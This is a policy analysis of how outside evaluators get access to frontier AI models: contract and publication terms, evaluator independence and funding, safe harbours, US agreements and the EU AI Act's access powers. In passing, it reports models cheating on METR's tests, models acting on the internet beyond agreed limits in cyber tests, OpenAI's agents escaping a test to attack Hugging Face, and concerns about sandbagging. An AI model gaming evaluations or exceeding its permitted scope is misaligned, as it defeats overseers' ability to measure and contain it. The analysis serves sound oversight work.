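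The Forum classifies assessments by whether their purpose is to confirm the developer's work, test its claims by other methods, or supplement its staff. Outsiders who supplement the staff may design an internal test or add capacity during a busy period without evaluating the developer's safety claims. Developers who report in a system card that outside experts took part should therefore explain what those experts did.

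*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that an agreement between evaluator and developer cover access rights, security and information handling, the evaluator's independence and conflicts of interest, and legal protections. It also warns that the parties may not anticipate every form of access the evaluator will need. METR, for instance, could not have known how badly cheating would distort its measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol until it started testing. An agreement that lists the permitted forms of access would therefore need a way to add to the list.

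Developers seem to have left parts of the scope too vague. In two outside cyber tests, models acted on the public internet beyond the intended limits. OpenAI (2026) then announced a review, in August 2026, of how it agrees scope with evaluators. The review would cover requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, isolation, credentials, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and how quickly evaluators report incidents. In one of the tests, UK AISI had given the models internet access and named the networks they could attack, but had not explicitly told them how they could use the internet. A contract that only lists permitted targets would also leave internet use undefined.

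### What the NDA covers

OpenAI's contract excerpts are useful because outsiders rarely see such terms. One excerpt makes the agreement's own terms confidential, so an evaluator bound by it could not publish its contract for comparison. The excerpts are illustrative and use different defined terms, which suggests that they come from more than one contract. They are also a year older than the November 2026 contracts for work inside OpenAI.

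The main publication clause lets evaluators use their work for research, academic publication and education, on three conditions. The use must be non-commercial. It must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without OpenAI's prior written permission. OpenAI must also review and approve the publication in writing.

The second condition is much stricter than it sounds because of how confidential information is defined. The definition includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and any work the evaluator creates using those models. For example, if SecureBio agreed to this clause and measured how well an unreleased model answers virology questions, the score would be OpenAI's confidential information.

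Waiting for the release helps, because the clause counts a model as non-public only if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed publication date. But the definition also covers individual versions and snapshots, so on a plain reading, an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version that is never released stays confidential even after OpenAI releases the finished product. These versions are often the most informative about dangerous capabilities.

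Another excerpt has more generous terms. The evaluator's confidentiality obligations end after two years, except for trade secrets. The terms also exempt non-commercial research on the version OpenAI made generally available, so an evaluator could repeat its tests on that version, with safeguards on, and publish the results. The evaluator can also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

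NDAs benefit evaluation. Without one, a developer would be foolish to hand over its internal test results, the design of its monitors or a model that answers every harmful request. METR values developers' ability to share technical details with outsiders who will not pass them on. An NDA becomes a problem when the developer also uses it to control what the evaluator concludes from those details.

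### Access and testing

Once the evaluator has signed, the developer grants access. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models and information that it intends to be public or production-ready, and it gives deeper access, such as a helpful-only model, when an evaluation needs it. The Forum also favours sharing only the minimum information necessary. In both accounts, the evaluator has to persuade the developer that it needs more.

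Kalkar and colleagues propose shifting some of that burden. Before testing began, the evaluator would write a plan stating its question, its methods and the evidence it needed. An oversight body would decide whether the request was proportionate to the risk. A company that objected would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would settle any remaining dispute. If the evidence did not arrive, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, and this would count as a valid result, so a developer could not earn a favourable finding by withholding unfavourable evidence.

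None of these bodies exists yet for private testing of frontier models, but an evaluator can adopt the last idea without one. SecureBio promises to state in its public report when it had too little access to assess something properly.

The evaluator has more control during the test. SecureBio chooses its own methods and sets terms for the developer in return. Developers may not train on any part of its evaluations, and they receive overall statistics, which makes it harder to optimise a model for particular tasks.

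### Who approves the report

OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It lists reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes the process from the evaluator's perspective.

METR signed what it calls a standard NDA. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its legal and communications teams had to review and approve METR's report. According to METR, both sides informally understood that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and intellectual property, not approving METR's conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other changes it considered problematic. It can freely publish the parts of its evaluation that depend only on information that is now public.

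METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, or as accountability that the public can rely on METR to provide.

METR still defends the arrangement. It thinks developers can reasonably check a report for accidental disclosures, and that evaluators and companies benefit from trying out the content and mechanics of an assessment before adding the friction of a formal oversight relationship. It calls the evaluation "an excellent step forward". This defence seems right for an experiment, because METR received information it would not otherwise have had and told readers about the restriction, which an evaluator could easily have made hard to notice.

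The warning deserves at least as much weight, though. METR's reassuring judgement of Sol's abilities relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so OpenAI could probably have blocked its publication, but had little reason to. If METR had reached an alarming conclusion from the same scores, the informal understanding might have held, but nobody outside the two organisations can tell, because this case didn't test it. If OpenAI had refused to allow publication, the confidentiality terms might also have prevented METR from explaining why its report was missing.

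It is also unclear why a check for confidential information needs the communications team. The team may be involved only to coordinate the publication date, for example, but its usual concern is how the company looks.

SecureBio describes a stricter rule. It shows developers its report in advance so that they can identify confidential business information for redaction, but it does not let them redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If it redacts anything, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. SecureBio has tested OpenAI's models before release and published its own report on GPT-5.5, so at least some work for OpenAI is possible under this rule.

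SecureBio's rule is harder to reconcile with the main publication clause in OpenAI's excerpts, which requires written approval and states no limit on the reasons for refusing it. SecureBio may have negotiated narrower terms, or it may rely on an informal understanding, as METR did. If its contract contains OpenAI's clause, the rule describes how SecureBio intends to behave, but OpenAI can still legally refuse approval.

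A developer could protect its secrets without a veto. In the system that Kalkar and colleagues propose, the developer and an oversight body would both receive the full report. The developer could correct problems or dispute findings, a panel of other evaluators would consider technical disputes, and any unresolved disputes would stay visible in the record. The public would get a shorter statement of what the evaluator had tested, the overall result and its limits. Even without the oversight body, a contract could limit the developer's review to specified kinds of information and set a deadline for it. Such a contract would put in writing what METR says was already its understanding with OpenAI.

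### The end of access

The developer can end access by revoking the evaluator's credentials, and access may also end when a fixed testing period expires. The evaluator's duties last longer, for two years in one of OpenAI's excerpts and indefinitely for trade secrets.

SecureBio commits to publishing corrections when it finds errors, but an evaluator who no longer has the checkpoint cannot rerun a test to check a result that someone later questions. There is also little public information about renewing access. Adan and colleagues recommend that access programmes put the terms for duration and renewal in writing, share them with participants and make them last several years.

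### AEF-1, the evaluators' own minimum conditions

Developers have set most of the terms so far. AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is an attempt by evaluators to set some of their own. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, which he chairs, and the first version dates from December 2025. Speakers at the launch in San Diego included people from METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the RAND Corporation, according to Transluce's launch notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*.

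Adan and colleagues summarise the conditions for a credible independent evaluation:

- At a minimum, the evaluator has open-ended access to query the model, so it can ask what it likes. Ideally it has access to the model's internals too.
- It has enough computing power to explore and to repeat its tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- It decides the scope and methods of the evaluation and how to present the results.
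- It is transparent about its methods.

Under conflict-of-interest rules, people should not take part in evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold equity in it.

SecureBio, which helped to develop AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will use, and another without safety filters or safety fine-tuning. In its reports, it discloses which configurations it tested, how long it had them, how any limits on its access probably affected its judgement of the risk, and whether the developer paid.

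Disclosure of this kind is probably the most useful part of AEF-1 in practice. An evaluator given only three days cannot force the developer to allow more time, but it can report the limit and list the tests it left out. A developer that repeatedly offers poor access would then have a public record of doing so. This only works if evaluators are willing to embarrass companies whose models they hope to test in the future.

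The condition on presenting results is harder to meet, because an evaluator cannot decide how to present its findings if the developer has an unlimited right to refuse publication. An evaluator that insists on AEF-1 might have to turn down a contract containing OpenAI's main publication clause. The developer could then find a less demanding evaluator or go without one.

Adan and colleagues raise a different objection, about who can get access in the first place. AEF-1 applies to evaluators who already have enough access for someone to assess whether its conditions were met. The organisations that drafted such standards mostly have the infrastructure to meet them, and may have built in assumptions that do not hold for poorer institutions. In an international test of AI agents in 2025, for example, Kenyan researchers created tasks on fraud and phishing and worked on test data in Kiswahili,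 but the tests ran on the lead institute's platform. There is no record of Kenya running a model itself, though it may have done so. A country that can only contribute questions could not independently check the models' answers.

### What the international network asked for

Developers and governments have also issued guidance, mainly on how to run a good test. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* in May 2026. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it explains that it wants reports on frontier models to disclose the system tested, the tools and harness, the methods used to draw out capabilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. These disclosures would help readers judge METR's cheating problem, for instance, or notice that an evaluator had used a poor harness.

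In its July 2026 guidance, NAAIMES also asks third-party evaluators to decide, before they begin, why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. It asks them to explain how each benchmark relates to that purpose, inspect its questions where possible, and check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. If they adjust their prompts as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

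An evaluator could follow all of this guidance and still have no right to publish. The guidance focuses on automated tests of what models can do and excludes safeguard testing, problems specific to agents and the interpretation of results. Its steps run from choosing an objective to debugging the test, and they assume that the evaluator already has access to the model.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a member of the network, has gone further on disclosure. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, giving enough detail for others to judge the quality of a test and, where feasible, repeat it. As UK AISI describes the proposal, evaluators would still withhold dangerous material, such as biological or cyber test data and working jailbreaks. Evaluators can judge for themselves whether publishing a jailbreak would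 help criminals, but they have to rely on the developer to say which technical details are commercially valuable, and a developer can claim that too much is secret.

### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, directly or through API credits and other subsidized use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. It refuses any work where funding depends on its findings.

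A ban on payment by results protects a single assessment fairly well, but it does less about an evaluator's interest in being hired again. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators have a reason to be lenient if companies can choose among them, because a company may not return to an evaluator that embarrassed it. They compare this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings.

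The comparison with rating agencies is useful, but the incentives differ somewhat. Banks needed a rating to sell their securities to many investors, whereas AI developers have mostly invited evaluators by choice. A developer could leave out an evaluator it disliked and still release the model, so an evaluator may worry more about losing early access than about losing a fee. But evaluators also know that a reputation for leniency would make their work worthless to everyone else. It is unclear whether the pressure to be lenient is weaker or stronger than it was for the rating agencies.

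Refusing payment does not make an evaluator independent. Adan and colleagues define independence as the freedom to reach and publish a judgement, and add that an evaluator must be able to run and repeat its tests and be stable enough as an institution to continue its work. They cite earlier work arguing that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure face pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access, even when nobody censors them. API credits create this kind of dependence because the provider can withdraw them.

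The evidence comes from twelve African projects. Those that controlled the design of a test but not the infrastructure achieved at most partial independence. The projects are not a representative sample, and the researchers worked only from public documents. But the problem is not specific to Africa. METR has far more money and influence than most of these projects, and it still cannot test an unreleased model that a developer declines to share.

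Disclosure can make the dependence visible. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators declare financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. It also suggests that rotating evaluators would reduce the risk of their becoming too familiar with one company. Rotation would be difficult, however. If only two or three organisations can test for a particular danger, the same ones would soon return. Each change would also take time, because the new evaluator would have to learn the developer's systems.

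Kalkar and colleagues add a rule from financial auditing that an evaluator should not sell advice or repairs to a company it evaluates. Otherwise the evaluator might be lenient with a company that could become a larger client, or end up grading its own advice.

### A pooled fund

If companies paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluators, an evaluator's pay would no longer depend on pleasing the company it was testing. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a version that could start without legislation. Frontier companies would contribute to an AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members to provide the initial money. Philanthropy has funded much of the evaluation work so far, but it is unpredictable and too small to support the field.

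The plan's speed is attractive, but the Forum belongs to the companies whose models the fund would pay people to test, and those companies could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's content decisions, has a similar problem. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, but the board still depends on Meta to add more money.

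Kalkar and colleagues want a law requiring companies to pay into a fund in advance, with fees based on the size of the company and the complexity of the assessment. A separate administrator would collect the money and select, assign and pay the evaluators, and neither companies nor evaluators would have a role in governing it. A protected reserve would pay for retests, incident response and attempts to replicate a finding, none of which the companies or the original evaluator could veto. American pharmaceutical companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their drugs since 1992, so there is a precedent for making an industry pay without letting it choose the reviewer.

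All four authors work at the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they belong to the field that such a fund would finance. Their point about choice is still valid, because evaluators would keep much of their incentive to be lenient if the fund paid them but companies chose them.

Developers who cannot choose their evaluators lose a security check. A company may reasonably object to giving a helpful-only model to an organisation that somebody else assigned. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body check evaluators' physical security and cybersecurity, and approve them only for particular kinds of work. This might be good enough, but the fund would then need much of the accreditation system that does not yet exist.

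A fund would also not give evaluators access to a model. The developer would still control the model and could still offer only three days on an ordinary API. A compulsory fund would have to come with a duty on developers to give the assigned evaluator access.

### Testing without an agreement

Researchers who test a released model through an ordinary customer account don't need an invitation or an NDA, and the developer doesn't review their paper. But they have to accept the developer's terms of service, which may forbid the test.

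The conflict is clearest when researchers test safeguards. To find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it to, and may try dozens of jailbreaks, as a criminal would. The company's monitoring may not distinguish between them, and the company can suspend the account. Adan and colleagues write that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Even if companies rarely carry out such threats, a doctoral student whose thesis depends on one API account has a good reason to choose a safer subject.

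*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that developers commit to two protections for good-faith safety research. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action by the company, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both because each protects against only one of these risks.

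*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for third-party evaluation and that developers' policies often discouraged it. HAI urged policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority. It expected this to bring more evaluations, from a wider range of people with more independence.

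To keep attackers from gaining protection by claiming to be researchers, a safe harbour could require researchers to register an account in advance, keep records, avoid harming other people and report serious flaws privately before publishing. It is harder to settle who should judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the developer decides, it can withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings it dislikes. An independent reviewer would be more credible, but would need to see the account's logs and act quickly enough to restore access while the research still mattered.

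Registration also has a drawback, because a developer could treat registered accounts differently. A researcher studying how a safeguard affects ordinary customers would then need an unregistered account, which lacks the protection that registration provides.

Some newer proposals would protect evaluators who have a licence or an agreement with a developer, but not researchers who have only a customer account. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* includes legal protections and a safe harbour among the terms of an agreement between an evaluator and a developer. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a June 2026 discussion draft of a US federal bill would shield licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

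## Government testing agreements and legal duties to give access

A private evaluator must accept a developer's terms to test an unreleased model, but a government can require access by law. The European Union has done this for general-purpose AI models. The United States and the United Kingdom still rely mainly on developers agreeing to give access.

The difference between a testing agreement and a legal duty to give access matters when a developer doesn't want a model examined, which is also when an outside test is likely to be most useful. It may not matter much while the developer is happy to cooperate.

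### The American agreements

In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The memoranda were the US government's first agreements of this kind with AI developers, and they set up a framework for the institute to receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart.

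Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. If so, a company could withhold a model without legal consequence. NIST's announcement also doesn't define a "major" model, so a company might reasonably think a modest update doesn't count.

In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In 2024 NIST wrote mostly about the science of AI safety, but the 2026 announcement focuses on national security. One of its stated aims is for the government to understand the state of international AI competition.

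By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. That is a large number for a voluntary scheme, but it doesn't measure how thorough the evaluations were.

Developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which few private evaluators could offer. To find out whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, a tester has to know the correct answers, some of which are secret. Government testers can ask questions with secret answers, but the public may never see the results.

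Evaluators from other parts of government may take part in testing. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security from several agencies, and may know more about weapons or cyberattacks than CAISI's own staff. But a company might hesitate to give them access to a model that will attack computer systems on request, since some agencies could want to use it themselves. A good agreement would limit what the government may do with the model besides testing it.

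It is unclear whether the CAISI agreements do so, because NIST's announcements only summarise them. The summaries also leave out how long CAISI keeps a model, whether it needs the company's permission to publish, and whether the company must wait for the results before releasing the model. Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts show how much such terms can matter. NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that CAISI cannot order a company to fix the problems it finds.

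### UK AISI's access

Voluntary access can vary widely. UK AISI was able to examine the internals of OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5 but did not get early access to Mythos 5.1.

UK AISI could not have insisted on more access. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces part of the EU's code of practice, includes a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. They note that UK AISI has no regulation to enforce, but still recommend it to the EU as an example because it has recruited leading technical staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying well and hiring quickly.

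That expertise is probably one of the main reasons companies cooperate. A skilled tester who finds a flaw in a safeguard before release may spare the developer an embarrassing discovery later. Companies have less incentive to cooperate if the test might show that they should postpone the release. Voluntary access therefore seems best suited to finding faults that a company can fix quickly, and less reliable for deciding whether to release a model at all.

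### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on early testing, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, it directs federal agencies to create a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners".

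The government would receive the model first. The trusted partners would receive it next, still early, to help protect critical infrastructure, among other things. The order applies to what it calls "covered frontier models", as the law firm Pillsbury notes.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still be within the limit. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The EU's code describes at least 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, as appropriate for most evaluations, so the American maximum would be only two days longer than the code's usual minimum.

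Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but delayed it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The text seems to have changed little during the delay, apart from the number of days. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed version nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The other notable change BGR Group found was that the commerce secretary joined the officials who must take part in the consultation.

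Mitchell reports that the order requires no licence, permit or advance clearance for a new model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless describes the voluntary framework as having mandatory implications. If most leading developers took part, a company that declined might have to explain why to its customers, and perhaps to a government it hoped to sell to. This pressure could persuade a company to join, but it would have less influence on which version of a model the company provides, or for how long.

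Leading American AI companies also promised outside assessment in the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. This promise is voluntary too, so an assessor cannot sue a company for refusing it access to a model. It could still be useful if companies turn it into contracts that specify which model versions, what information and how much time an assessor will get.

### State laws

American states are passing their own binding rules, including a series of laws on frontier models in New York and California mentioned by Pillsbury. But a law can regulate frontier models without giving outsiders access to them. For instance, California's requirement that AI auditors register by 2029 should help people find out who is auditing AI systems, but registration alone does not give an auditor access to a model. To secure access, a law would also have to require developers to provide it and penalise those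 who refuse.

Congress may also temporarily override some state rules. In June 2026, Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft that would do this and create a federal framework for AI. A company that expects the draft to pass has less reason to build its testing arrangements around any one state's requirements.

### When the EU can demand a model

The EU's AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, and further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these further duties.

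*Article 92* of the EU AI Act, available online from the European Commission, gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, the power to demand access to a model and evaluate it. The AI Office can use this power to check whether a provider is complying with the Act when the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also use it to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

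The process can then go as follows.

1. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. This step is optional.
2. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states.
3. The Commission sends the provider a request for access. The request gives the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to comply.
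4. The provider gives access through an API or other technical means, which can include source code.
5. The AI Office evaluates the model, or independent experts do so on the Commission's behalf.

To use the article, the AI Office has to show that it lacks information or is investigating a risk. The article does not require the office to test every new model, and these conditions would make it hard to use for that purpose. CAISI does not have to show either condition, but it can test a model only if the developer agrees.

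### How deep the EU's access can go

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* contains the detailed rules. The European Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it took effect on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while the model is running, and it can request as much access as the provider gives its own employees. AL3, the highest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, does not list source code or hosting infrastructure. The regulation comes close to meeting Apollo's demand that outsiders get whatever access the developer's own testers had, but only for the Commission and the experts it appoints.

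The Commission can specify the speed and capacity that the provider's system must offer, which would prevent a provider from offering an API so slow that evaluators manage only a handful of attempts. More generally, technical constraints must not materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission can also require the provider to disable logging of the Commission's access. This would protect private test questions but deprive the provider of a record that might reveal a stolen credential or a careless tester. The regulation therefore allows the Commission to require this only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

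Any access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation. The AI Office would struggle to justify asking for a model's weights if it wanted to know how often the model refuses dangerous requests. It would have a much better case for asking to see the model's internals if it were testing whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Who may test for the Commission

The Commission can choose experts through a public call, keep a standing list of them, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. The provider may object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not qualify. This removes one of the main weaknesses of private testing, which is that the company chooses who tests its model.

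It also makes suitable experts harder to find. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI model providers over at least the previous 12 months. Most experienced evaluators are likely to have such contracts, because developers are unlikely to show them an unreleased model without one. A confidentiality agreement like METR's might count as such a contract.

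Previous work for the Commission is another factor, so repeated appointments could raise questions about an expert's independence. The regulation requires the Commission to consider these ties but does not state that any one of them disqualifies an expert. Banning all experts with such ties might leave the Commission with independent testers who have no experience testing frontier models.

Experts must also have suitable security procedures before their appointment and maintain them throughout it. A provider that has to hand over its source code will reasonably want to know that the Commission has checked these procedures properly.

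### What happens if a provider refuses

According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for providers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission cannot impose a fine quickly. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can also ask to see the Commission's file, and they may then argue about which documents are confidential. A company could replace the model before the case ends, although the Commission has five years from the refusal to impose a fine, and its investigative steps restart that period.

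In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the EU market. It can do this if it finds a prima facie infringement (one that appears to exist on first examination) and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. For a large developer, exclusion from the market is probably a stronger threat than the fine, because a frontier model may lead its competitors for only a few months.

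### Models that are still in testing

The main uncertainty is whether the EU can demand a model before its release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts say the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave the example of the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test.

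If this is how the Commission uses the Act, Article 92 would usually give evaluators access only after customers have the model. The AI Office could still order changes or restrictions, but faults are easiest to fix before release. CAISI and UK AISI have often tested models at that stage, although they cannot compel developers to give access.

The official's interpretation would also give the Commission authority over an unreleased model only after containment had failed, although a better time for an outside inspection would have been before the test. Punto Informatico expects that the companies may challenge the interpretation in court. They could plausibly argue that a company has not placed a model on the EU market just because the model harmed someone there during a failed test. The Commission could answer that an exemption for testing should not cover a model that is no longer confined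 to the test.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills part of this gap by calling for outside tests before release. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, but companies that don't sign must still comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

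Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models separately for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. Four risks are always included: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A company with an outside test for cyberattacks would therefore still need one for manipulation, unless an exception applied.

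One exception is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares the new model with a reference model that either was released before the code or has passed the full risk assessment. The new model must not create any materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that would make the new model more dangerous.

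This seems reasonable for a minor update. A new flagship model should rarely qualify, because companies release flagships to score higher. But the developer runs the benchmarks and decides what counts as a minor increase, so a company could release a series of small improvements without ever bringing in an outside evaluator. The conditions are designed to make that difficult. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

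The other exception applies if a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If no suitable evaluator is available, it can go ahead with its risk assessment but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

Evaluators are scarce, so this could happen often, especially for manipulation, which may have even fewer specialists than the other risks. The exception is fair to a company that has searched honestly. However, evaluators may also turn down work because they lack time or because the contract would restrict what they publish. A developer should not be able to rely on the exception if its own terms drove evaluators away, but the code does not directly address that case.

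### "Adequate" and "appropriate" access

Under the code, developers must give external evaluators "adequate" access, information, time and other resources. Adequate access includes, "as appropriate", the model's activations and gradients, its logits (the raw numbers behind its token probabilities), its chains of thought, and a version with the fewest safety measures. Because of that qualifier, a developer could accept the general duty and still argue that its evaluators do not need a particular item.

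The evaluators would have a good reply in some cases. The code requires tests to use state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of deception by the model, including sandbagging. If a model recognises tests without mentioning it in its chain of thought, as Apollo fears, an evaluator may need access to the model's activations to meet that requirement. Access that is too shallow for a required test can hardly be adequate. The argument is weaker for a simple test of biological knowledge, where the evaluator may need no more than a helpful-only model and enough time.

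The code gives 20 business days only as an example of a period that is appropriate for most risks and methods, so a developer with a good reason could offer less time.

The AI Office can at least find out what access evaluators received. Before release, each signatory must send it a report describing the evaluators' access and resources, or arrange for the evaluators to provide this information directly. The signatory also includes any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. A signatory that used no outside evaluator has to justify that choice. The public does not see the same information, but a regulator with reports from several companies could notice, for example, if one company always gave evaluators only three days.

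### Free access after release

Once a model is on the market, signatories to the code must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its chains of thought, and a corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. They must publish their criteria for judging applications, which would help newcomers who are waiting for an invitation. The exception for similarly safe or safer models also applies here.

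Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing what they find. Researchers with ordinary accounts have long wanted such protections. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

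That procedure can delay publication by no more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. This is much better for evaluators than the clause in OpenAI's published excerpts, which requires written approval and sets no deadline. But the code applies this limit only to testing after release, so an evaluator who tests an unreleased checkpoint would still need to negotiate a deadline.

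### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter had supported a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone. They also thought the Commission should change its hiring rules to compete for technical experts. With so few people, the AI Office could probably carry out only a few thorough evaluations at a time and would depend heavily on the outside experts it can appoint.

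The European Commission began by requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. More than 30 companies received separate requests about training data and copyright.

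The questions about external evaluations could lead to a demand for access, because the AI Office can use Article 92 if a provider's answers are insufficient, as Mondaq explains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes information requests as the foundation of the enforcement system, and providers that ignore them or give misleading answers risk a fine.

The Commission sharpened its language after the incidents with OpenAI's agents. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

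Punto Informatico reported that in October Virkkunen confirmed an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had asked both companies about safety, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. These subjects closely match those of the August requests, so it is unclear whether the companies received new questions or Virkkunen was naming the recipients of the earlier ones.

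All of these accounts describe requests for information, and none reports that the Commission has demanded access to a model. That is understandable after a few months, since the law expects the AI Office to gather information first. The EU currently has stronger legal power than the American and British institutes but much less experience testing frontier models. Only the first contested use of Article 92 will show how quickly the Commission can get working access to a model.

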